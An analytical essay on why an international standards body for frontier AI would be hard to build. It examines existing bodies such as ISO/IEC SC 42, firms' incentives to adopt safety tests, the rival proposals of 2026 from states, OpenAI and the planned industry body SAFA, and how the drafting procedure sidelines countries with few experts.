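# Why an international standards body for frontier AI would be hard to build

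## What an international AI standards body would do

An international AI standards body is a proposed organisation in which states would agree on common safety rules and tests for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to regulate these models at home, and the companies that build them publish their own safety policies. But a model from one country can do harm in another, and a government that requires slow, careful testing may worry about losing investment to a country with laxer rules.

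States have faced similar problems before. Thompson and Snidal describe how the spread of trade in the nineteenth century led governments to found technical unions that set common standards, such as the International Telegraphic Union of 1865. Whether such a union would suit AI depends a good deal on what a standard is and why anyone follows one.

### Standards, laws and company policies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) provide the usual definition of a standard: a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, so as to bring a useful degree of order to some activity. The definition appears in a joint guide to terms that ISO (2004) published and confirmed as current twenty years later. *Can we standardise the frontier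 of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi), which draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, uses the same definition. Consensus requires that nobody keeps up serious opposition on an important point, but it does not require unanimity. HZN, the Croatian standards body, prints the definition with a note that standards should rest on consolidated results of science, technology and experience, which is a demanding condition for a field whose test methods are a few years old.

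Trade lawyers distinguish a standard from a law by whether people must comply with it. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, conformity with a standard is voluntary, while conformity with a "technical regulation" is mandatory, according to a Jean Monnet Program course text (2025). The agreement still gives international standards some influence through a voluntary code. Under that code, according to the US International Trade Administration, standards writers in member countries should start from international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

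A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it usually applies to companies only after a state passes a law to implement it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It classifies standards as "soft law", along with codes of conduct and voluntary resolutions.

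Company policies differ from standards in who writes and approves them. Around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies committed to publishing policies that set out levels of risk and what they would do at each level (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Such a policy may be detailed and sincere, but the firm that wrote it can rewrite it. An early edition of the standards vocabulary, ISO (1976), asked for the cooperation and general approval of all the interests that a standard affects, and a company policy does not have that approval.

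The European Union's AI Act shows how a voluntary standard can become binding, or nearly so. The Act states many duties in general terms and leaves the detail to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows their standards will receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities will presume it has met the corresponding legal duty. A company can choose not to follow them, but it must then show by other means that it meets the law, which is why Roberts and Ziosi call the standards de facto mandatory. Many of these standards derive from ISO and IEC documents, so a non-binding text agreed by international experts can end up determining what a company must do to sell in Europe. Some laws go further and explicitly require compliance with a named standard.

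### The bodies that already exist

ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies or committees, one for each country, with equal votes. IEC deals with electrical and electronic technology and ISO with most of the rest. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, points out that members set the agenda by approving the proposals that ISO and IEC take up. Both organisations also earn money by selling the finished standards, most of which are behind a paywall.

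The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) grew out of the telegraph union founded in 1865 and is now a United Nations agency whose members are states. Its AI standards mostly concern the use of AI inside communication networks. Fort relays a complaint that the ITU's loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several large US companies dropped out as a result. She thinks ISO and IEC are more promising bodies for developing AI standards.

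Most of the formal international work takes place in SC 42, the subcommittee on AI that ISO and IEC run jointly. ISO/IEC's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) traces it to a resolution at a meeting in Vladivostok; ISO gives the year as 2017 and names the American National Standards Institute as the subcommittee's secretariat. National bodies can join as voting "participating" members or non-voting "observing" members. At the end of 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members, 16 observing members and six published standards. Roberts and Ziosi found 45 participating and 25 observing members. The subcommittee has covered vocabulary, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, but Fort observes that most of its work concerns AI in general and little is specific to frontier safety.

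Safety institutes, which are newer than these committees, are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. By August 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had one, and the EU's AI Office did similar work. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ten countries and the EU have agreed to form a network of institutes. China was not among them. In early 2025 it had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together covered the same functions. The institutes have testing expertise that standards committees often lack, but they have no formal procedure for many countries to approve a text.

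### Why firms adopt some standards and not others

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, sort standards by the problem that each one solves. They ask whether the parties face a coordination problem or a prisoners' dilemma, and whether the trouble arises from technology or from public policy. Roberts and Ziosi apply the resulting four cases to AI under the names technological interconnectivity, transactional interconnectivity, physical externalities and policy externalities. (An externality is an effect on someone who had no part in the decision.)

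Technological interconnection standards let separate systems work together. Two railways, for example, need the same track gauge for trains to run from one to the other. They may disagree strongly over which gauge to use, but once they agree, neither gains by leaving, so nobody needs to inspect for compliance. Transactional standards, such as template contracts, save people from negotiating new terms each time. The few examples in AI come from the open-source community, which uses standard licences to set the terms for sharing models and datasets.

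Physical externalities include pollution and most of the risks that people associate with AI safety. Policy externalities arise when one jurisdiction's rules change what people do in another, as when a company applies EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product would cost more. Many AI standards are meant to address both, since a common safety framework also saves companies from having to meet a different one in each country.

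The incentives to run a safety test are quite different from the incentives to adopt a common rail gauge. Suppose there are five developers, and a thorough test costs the developer that runs it 3 units. Each test makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 1 unit to each of the five, because an accident at any of them would bring distrust and emergency rules on them all. It is also worth something to the public. If all five test, each gets 5 units of benefit at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that skips its own test while the others run theirs gets 4 units and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, running its own test costs a developer 3 units and returns 1, so each has a reason to skip. If they all skip, they all get zero, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. The numbers are invented, but the incentive to skip exists whenever a test costs a developer more than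 that developer gains from it.

A safety standard therefore needs an outside incentive. The history of the internet fits this. ISO tried to write internet standards but lost out to a newer group, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Firms needed their networks to connect and would back whichever body could connect them. AI companies have had much less need to connect their models to one another's. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that firms seldom adopt international AI standards, and that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards committees.

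The evidence is limited because no public dataset records who uses which standard, and the interviews centred on fairness in language models, so they offer little direct evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. There is also some counterevidence, since companies have started to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report testing their models for some dangerous capabilities without any standards body telling them to. A firm has private reasons to test, such as protecting its reputation, but much less reason to accept a test designed by someone else, with a pass mark that might delay a release.

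Law is the most obvious outside incentive. Customers could supply another by demanding certificates from their suppliers, as large retailers do in other trades, but Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this would work well for AI because there are few sellers and the buyers are spread across every industry. Belfield proposes allowing only countries with a certified regime of frontier regulation to import the most advanced AI chips. This would put pressure on governments as well as firms, which matters because governments face the same dilemma. A state that requires its companies to test loses time and money, while other countries share the safety benefits.

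### From an atomic agency to a list of tasks

Support for a new body grew in mid-2023, when academics, companies, governments and public figures including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA writes safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield's imagined International AI Agency would do the same three jobs for AI.

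Critics of the comparison argued that the main states did not agree on the danger from AI as they had on the danger from nuclear weapons, that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and that the IAEA had failed anyway. Belfield responds to the point about software that companies need enormous numbers of scarce chips and the electricity of a small city to make a frontier model, and that an inspector can find both. That is a fair reply about training, but it doesn't apply to the finished model, which is a file that people can copy. Belfield also concedes that his scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduce the need for concentrated hardware. He is more hopeful about agreement among states than his evidence allows, since he grants that scientists have reached no consensus on the risks of future models.

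In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify states rather than inspect companies. Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the French AI summit, called for a World AI Organisation to set binding standards for AI systems and their audits. More proposals came in 2026. Three tasks recur across the proposals: writing standards, verifying that companies and states comply, and bringing states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

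Existing bodies already write a fair amount of AI standards and guidance. SC 42 produces international standards, CEN and CENELEC produce European ones, and industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons issue guidance and benchmarks that often work like standards without the formal status. Detailed test methods for the newest models are in short supply. A standard that gives a shipping container's dimensions and strength is enough to build and test one, but Roberts and Ziosi argue that an AI standard must be supplemented by more detailed technical specifications, which slow-moving standards committees are poorly suited to write. They would have the safety institutes and industry groups write those specifications instead.

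Verification is less developed. Safety institutes and private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models, but none has authority comparable to the IAEA's to inspect across borders. Scholefield and colleagues also relay a concern that, because of security clearances, an institute may get deep access only to models built by companies in its own country. The institutes would then need mutual recognition, an agreement by which one state accepts tests done in another. The British institute has also stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

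The closest existing model for convening states is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At Seoul the following year, governments said they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. But a model may cross a threshold between summits, and when Belfield wrote, the series had no permanent secretariat, so each host government supplied one. It is also unclear what the threshold should measure. Capability is what matters, but developers often discover it only after training, so most proposals use the number of calculations that go into training a model as a stand-in. Even among people who broadly agree with one another, the figures that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

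### Where the difficulties lie

Any body that took on these tasks would face unequal representation. A country with a seat and a vote has little influence if it lacks experts to send. According to the people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed, richer countries send far larger delegations to SC 42, and members from the Global South often abstain because they have taken less part in the work.

National laws also differ, sometimes so much that one standard cannot satisfy two of them. Under an American rule of thumb for fair hiring, a selection rate for a protected group below four fifths of the rate for the most favoured group may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that a system built to a standard containing this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Fairness is an especially value-laden subject, and a test for something like help with cyberattacks may be easier to use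 across countries. But someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, and states disagree about that.

Wide participation and technical rigour also conflict. Fort rates three possible groups of countries on how fast they could respond, how legitimate others would find them and how much expertise they would bring. The countries that signed the Seoul declaration, all of them rich and on good terms, score high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group as wide as SC 42 scores high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. One centred on the United States and China scores high on expertise and middling on the other two. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but they are consistent with what standards experts told Roberts and Ziosi. The experts said that efforts to open the committees to more people had slowed them down, because newcomers who could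 not attend regularly kept reopening questions that the others had nearly settled.

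## Deciding who founds the body

The founders of a standards body write its first rules and decide who may join later, so the choice of founders largely determines how the body balances speed, legitimacy and expertise. There are five main routes. States could create an institution through the United Nations, or a smaller group of willing states could go ahead without the others. The United States could lead a network of safety institutes. The AI companies could set up a body of their own. Governments could also give more work to ISO, IEC and ITU instead of founding a new body. Most of these routes gained public backers in the second half of 2026, and the signatures show fairly clearly who has been willing to join whom.

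### A United Nations institution

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the margins of the UN General Assembly. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

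Twenty-two leaders signed on the first day. They were Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some press reports mistakenly gave the number of countries as 22. The organisers left the list open to others.

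The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the launch, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Italy and Poland were also missing, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Von der Leyen's signature therefore does not represent every government in the European Union.

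A UN institution could claim an authority that a body founded any other way would lack, because every state that a frontier model might harm would have a seat. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so an institution with real powers would need a treaty, which any state could decline to ratify. The Call is far from such a treaty. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and the word "explore" commits the signatories to very little.

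Its organisers hedged as well. Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally like a new body within the UN, similar to the IAEA, but InfoCom reports that he left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. He hopes the United States and China will join. Støre thought the UN had a broad remit and the G7 and G20 could be more focused forums. He asked for more involvement from the G7 and from Britain's coming presidency of the G20, although the British government had not signed his text.

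The UN already has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings for governments and others, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel released its first thematic brief on the day of the Call, and Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the Call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. He also encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

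Neither body writes standards. The panel could still help whoever does, because states lack a shared view of the danger and a respected scientific account might partly supply one. But states that agree on the risks can still disagree about how much risk to accept, and a pass mark depends on that decision.

### A coalition of the willing

Willing states can start without the others and bring companies with them. One such attempt, a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026, produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign, and neither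 did the large American developers Google, Meta and xAI.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by technical standards and test methods that keep pace with the models. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test protocols and risk assessments. The developers also committed to mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This commitment is more specific than anything in the Call.

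The Paris text is softer than the Call on other points. The Call asks for mandatory testing before deployment, whereas the developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. That wording leaves a company much room to decide when evaluation is appropriate. The signatories also promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so the power to set binding standards would remain with national authorities. They agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting, but did not propose a new institution.

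A coalition like this gets its authority from its members' laws and markets. France and Canada can regulate Mistral AI and Cohere directly because those companies are based there. They have less power over Anthropic and OpenAI, whose government did not sign, although they could attach conditions to sales in their countries. Even some European firms are based outside the coalition. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, and neither Germany nor Italy was among the nine.

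### A network led by the United States

OpenAI has argued for American leadership since the summer. In an op-ed in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a "US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards and analyse capabilities and risks. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Later that month, employees of several rival AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

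OpenAI set out its plan more fully in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, the same day as the Call. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the proposal followed talks between the United States and China and came shortly before Altman was due to speak at the UN. The proposal's two main parts are a mechanism for making national and international standards complement each other and a common set of measurements and incident-reporting protocols. OpenAI was particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors.

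National safety institutes and other technical bodies would do the work together. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists India, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea among the countries whose existing networks OpenAI would use. The standards could cover how to measure capabilities, how humans should oversee automated research, and how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create licensing, approval requirements or mandatory reviews before release.

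This route has practical advantages. The institutes already test models and can agree on a method without a treaty. Altman's version also supplies the outside incentive a safety standard needs, since a country that wants access to the best models would have a reason to follow the rules. OpenAI also makes a reasonable case, quoted by Asianet Newsable in *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*, that the United States is well placed to lead because of its position in AI and its influence in finance, trade and defence.

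But access works as an incentive only for countries that cannot build comparable systems, and it makes the standard depend on whoever controls the access. A government outside the network could easily see the rules as American industrial policy. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because shared measurements without an approval requirement would burden it much less than the mandatory testing that the Call's signatories want. Measurements have to come before any sensible pass mark, so this interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to notice what the company left out. The largest uncertainty is whether the US government wants to take on this role.

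### A body run by the companies

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the body as modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms. On 24 September The Information reported, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

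SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and spell out what the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also support outside organisations that test models before deployment, but the working group was still debating whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

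The companies had first wanted a partnership with the federal government. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's account that the White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved. OpenAI has since committed to building a voluntary effort with other laboratories "with or without government support".

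A purely private body would lack the legal backing that FINRA has. American law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, whereas a developer that left SAFA would lose only some goodwill, unless customers, insurers or governments began to insist on membership. The companies may have hoped that federal oversight would solve this, and Asianet Newsable reports that some of their representatives still expect a relationship with the government later.

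SAFA would have one advantage over every other founder because its members own the models. They know which tests their systems already pass, and they could give evaluators access immediately, without a law. They could also use that knowledge to write a standard around what they already do. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be included in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the new body would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers who had no part in writing the rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such a body would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations to answer public worry.

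### More work for the existing bodies

ISO, IEC and ITU already exist, so no one would have to found them. The United States and China both take part in all three, and China is active in ITU committees. Trade rules also recognise the ISO and IEC approval procedure, and SAFA or a coalition would have to earn that recognition over time. If the only goal were to bring the two leading AI powers together with many other countries, governments would not need a new institution.

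The companies have mostly stayed away from the AI committees and are harder to bring in. A larger role for ISO and IEC would therefore depend on leaving the detailed test methods to others, as Roberts and Ziosi suggest. It would also need a political sponsor. The signatories of the Call and those of the Paris Declaration said they wanted to build on what exists, but neither text names ISO, IEC or ITU. The Paris signatories singled out the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the safety institutes formed, as a way to make test results easier to compare.

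### What the United States and China will accept

The United States and China disagree about whether there should be a global body, as well as about what it should do. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. China has been more supportive of global institutions, or at least of one that it would help to design. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

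The United States and China have been willing to talk to each other about AI. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At a summit in Washington the same month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. But the two governments used different terms for the subject. The White House called it "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that wording, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

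An incident channel would be much smaller than a standards body, but it would require some of the same work. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line. If the two governments answered these questions, they would have written a common definition of an incident, and most standards start with a common definition. In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further and said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

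Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check compliance. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious. It said both countries should guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The two sides set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, with preparations again handled through the trade talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

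This dialogue is unlikely to lead to a founding conference. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The dialogue also doesn't include third countries or companies, and because it is part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

### Who stands behind each text

The table sets the five efforts of 2026 side by side. For the Call it uses the signatures on the day of the launch.

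| Text or plan | States behind it | Developers behind it | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries, plus the President of the European Commission | None | United States, China, Britain, France |
| OpenAI's proposal, 21 September | None; OpenAI names eight countries as possible partners | OpenAI | China is not among the countries named |
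| SAFA, planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | None | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta, xAI, Chinese developers |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and five others | United States, China, Germany; Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers |
| US-China AI dialogue, from September | United States, China | None | All other states and all developers |

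No row contains the United States, China and all the main laboratories, and the only row with either country has no developers. Even taken together, the rows omit Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. Meta and xAI did sign a voluntary White House accord in late September, but no other government joined it.

Of the 24 countries that signed the Call or the Paris Declaration, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. OpenAI takes part in three of the five efforts, more than any other participant.

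Signatures are a rough measure of willingness to cooperate. A government may decline to sign because it dislikes one phrase or was asked too late, and a company may cooperate with testers without signing anything. But a body founded from these lists would have to choose between the states that control the technology and the companies that would follow its rules voluntarily.

### Starting small and widening later

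One option is to found the body with whichever governments are ready. A small group can agree sooner, and it can test a standard on real models before asking a hundred governments to adopt it. The precedents in finance are encouraging. The Basel Committee on bank supervision and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering both began as small clubs, and their standards spread well beyond their members. Frontier AI might suit this approach especially well, because a handful of countries are home to nearly all the leading developers, and the right two governments could cover most of the risk.

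But they would have to be the two with the main developers. The Call has ten times as many countries behind it as the US-China dialogue but covers far fewer of the most capable models. A small group of states without the main developers has the drawback of excluding others but gains little speed, because it still has to persuade the outsiders who matter most.

The case against starting with a few countries is that those that come later may refuse rules they didn't help write. Those rules may favor the founders. Suppose the founders require a costly safety test for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and set the threshold just above what their own smaller firms use. A country whose smaller firms use more computing would inherit a rule that exempts the founders' smaller firms but not its own. It could ask for a change, but the founders would already have built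 their tests and laws around the old threshold.

The events of 2026 offer a little evidence for this worry. France and Britain were not among the Call's first signatories, although it was open to them. Seven weeks later both signed the Paris Declaration, which mentions the Call approvingly as part of its groundwork. They seem to have preferred a new text to joining someone else's, but the Paris text was also weaker on testing and did not ask for a new institution, and either difference could explain their choice just as well.

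Stubb would leave the institution undefined until the United States and China are at the table. That removes the complaint about inherited rules, but it means having no rules to show in the meantime. Altman would let a US-led group write the standards, then offer other countries access to the technology to draw them in. That could be a strong attraction for most countries, but China would be harder to persuade because it has its own developers and is trying to depend less on American hardware. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could obtain under licence, as they tried to build up their own supply. He also thought they were many years behind. If he is right on both counts, access to American technology still has value to China, but China is already working to do without it.

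On balance, the case for starting small is stronger for technical matters, such as a common format for test results, than for deciding which models may be released. A country that joins later can easily adopt a reporting format designed by others, but it has much more to lose from a release rule that others wrote with their own companies in mind.

### One body or several

Governments might do better to strengthen several existing bodies than to found one that does everything. The UN panel can assess the science, the safety institutes can develop tests, ISO and IEC can turn settled methods into formal standards, and the US and China can warn each other about incidents. If a dispute blocks one part of this work, the rest can continue. OpenAI supports an effort of this kind called Appia, which it describes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Appia is meant to give national and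 international institutions a shared technical language so that they can trust each other's work without merging.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks and by holding developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the delay, but his alternative depends on the EU and the United States both choosing to enforce, and it gives other countries no say in what gets enforced. A government can also prosecute under existing law while it negotiates a new agreement, so the two approaches compete mainly for political attention.

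The standard objection to having several bodies is that states and companies will go forum shopping, which means choosing whichever body is most lenient. Suppose three bodies certify frontier models. One requires six weeks of outside testing, another requires two, and the third accepts the developer's own report. If governments and customers treat the certificates as equal, a developer racing to release a model will choose the third. The stricter bodies will lose applicants and may relax their tests to win them back.

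The result changes if the European Union, for example, accepts only the six-week test. A developer that wants to sell there has to pass it, and gains little from also passing the easier ones. So overlap is dangerous mainly when developers can substitute one certificate for another. If each body controls something a developer needs, such as entry to a large market, overlap can push standards up, though the developer may have to pay for several sets of tests.

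The texts of 2026 already give developers a range to choose from. The Call's signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, the Paris signatories want independent evaluation where appropriate, and OpenAI's standards would not by themselves require any review before release. No certificates are issued under these texts yet, so developers cannot shop for the easiest one. But a company can already endorse only the least demanding text and truthfully say that it supports international safety standards.

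States can also favor whichever forum suits them. Small states have the most to gain from the UN, where each has a vote, while the United States has more weight in a network it leads or in direct talks with China. A government that dislikes a proposal in one forum can say that the subject belongs in another. With several forums open, it can keep doing this for a long time without rejecting a common standard outright.

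A single body would remove some of these exits, but only for the states that joined it, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much sign of joining one on the other's terms. For now, the more realistic safeguard is for all the bodies to apply a common minimum standard and publish results that outsiders can compare. The Paris signatories' promise to publish findings in a standard format is a modest step toward this. The relationship between SAFA and CAISI may be an early test. If SAFA's evaluations were added to the government's, as some members of the working group want, developers would face more scrutiny than they do today. If developers could instead choose between the two, they would have an obvious reason to prefer the one their own industry set up.

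## Making membership count for states with few experts

A new body could give every country a seat and a vote, and many would still have little effect on the content of its standards. At a UN summit on AI in Geneva in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over the rules for AI and not just "a performative seat at the table". Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) that she mostly talked about how hard it is for 193 states to agree. But a seat can be performative even when states agree fairly easily, because the people who draft a standard settle most of its content well before anyone votes.

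### From a proposal to a ballot

SC 42 is a good place to see how this happens, because it follows a procedure that ISO/IEC (2026) publish in full.

A country's work on international standards starts at home, where its standards body gathers experts from companies, universities and government in a mirror committee. This national group follows the same subjects as the international committee and agrees on the country's position. It needs at least a secretary to read the incoming drafts and a few experts whose employers will let them spend time on comments. China has much more than this. SESEC (2026), a project that posts a European standards expert to China, reported that over 400 people came to the Chinese AI committee's Standards Week in December 2025, which included 12 working group meetings in three days. In a country with few AI specialists, one official may have to follow SC 42 along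 with several other committees.

The first international step is a proposal for new work, in which the proposer justifies the project, nominates someone to lead it and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. This can take a lot of preparation. Singapore's proposed standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), it builds on a testing toolkit and a starter kit that a Singapore government agency had already developed. A country that has never tested a model would struggle to write even the outline of such a standard.

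Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of the countries in favour must also commit experts to the project. Forty countries could vote for a proposal and still fail to start it if only three of them could commit experts. The organisations' management boards can make an exception where very few members have the relevant knowledge. Opposing a proposal takes less expertise, but a vote against counts only if the country gives its reasons in writing.

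A working group then writes the draft. Participating members appoint its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and work by consensus, so a country cannot use its vote at this stage. Someone has to attend the meetings, know how models are tested and argue about wording, usually in English, for as long as the drafting lasts. An expert who stops contributing can lose their place, and the country must then wait a year before reappointing that person. ISO and IEC do not cover most of these costs. An ISO/IEC account of what standards work costs includes spending by national bodies, travel and the value of the experts' time.

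When the draft is ready, it goes to all the committee's members for comment, usually for eight weeks. Commenting is the cheapest way to influence the text, since a country can do it by email, and the committee must respond to every comment. But eight weeks is a short time to read a technical draft, consult people at home and propose better wording. A written objection may also fail to stop the draft, because an objection counts as sustained opposition only if people voice it at a minuted meeting and an important part of the interests concerned maintains it. The committee's leaders judge whether that has happened. However, any two participating members, even those with small delegations, can force a meeting at this stage on a draft that the secretariat wants to move forward.

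Two ballots follow, one of 12 weeks on the enquiry draft and one of six weeks on the final draft. Every national standards body can vote in both, including those that don't belong to the committee. The technical content can no longer be changed by the final ballot. A vote against counts only if the country gives technical reasons, and abstentions aren't counted.

A member that follows one project from start to finish thus has four deadlines to meet. At the end of 2020, ISO listed 22 SC 42 standards under development, which would make 88 deadlines over the life of the projects, not counting any redrafting. Participating members must vote each time or risk losing that status. But an abstention counts as taking part, so a country can keep its status by abstaining on every ballot and joining every second committee meeting online.

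### Who takes part in SC 42

Outsiders can see little of this work, because no public record shows who proposed or drafted most standards. Roberts and Ziosi therefore relied on their 50 interviews. They chose a varied group, including people who write standards in the formal bodies, people from competing groups such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use the standards. Those who write standards know the procedure best, but they also have an interest in their institution's success. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

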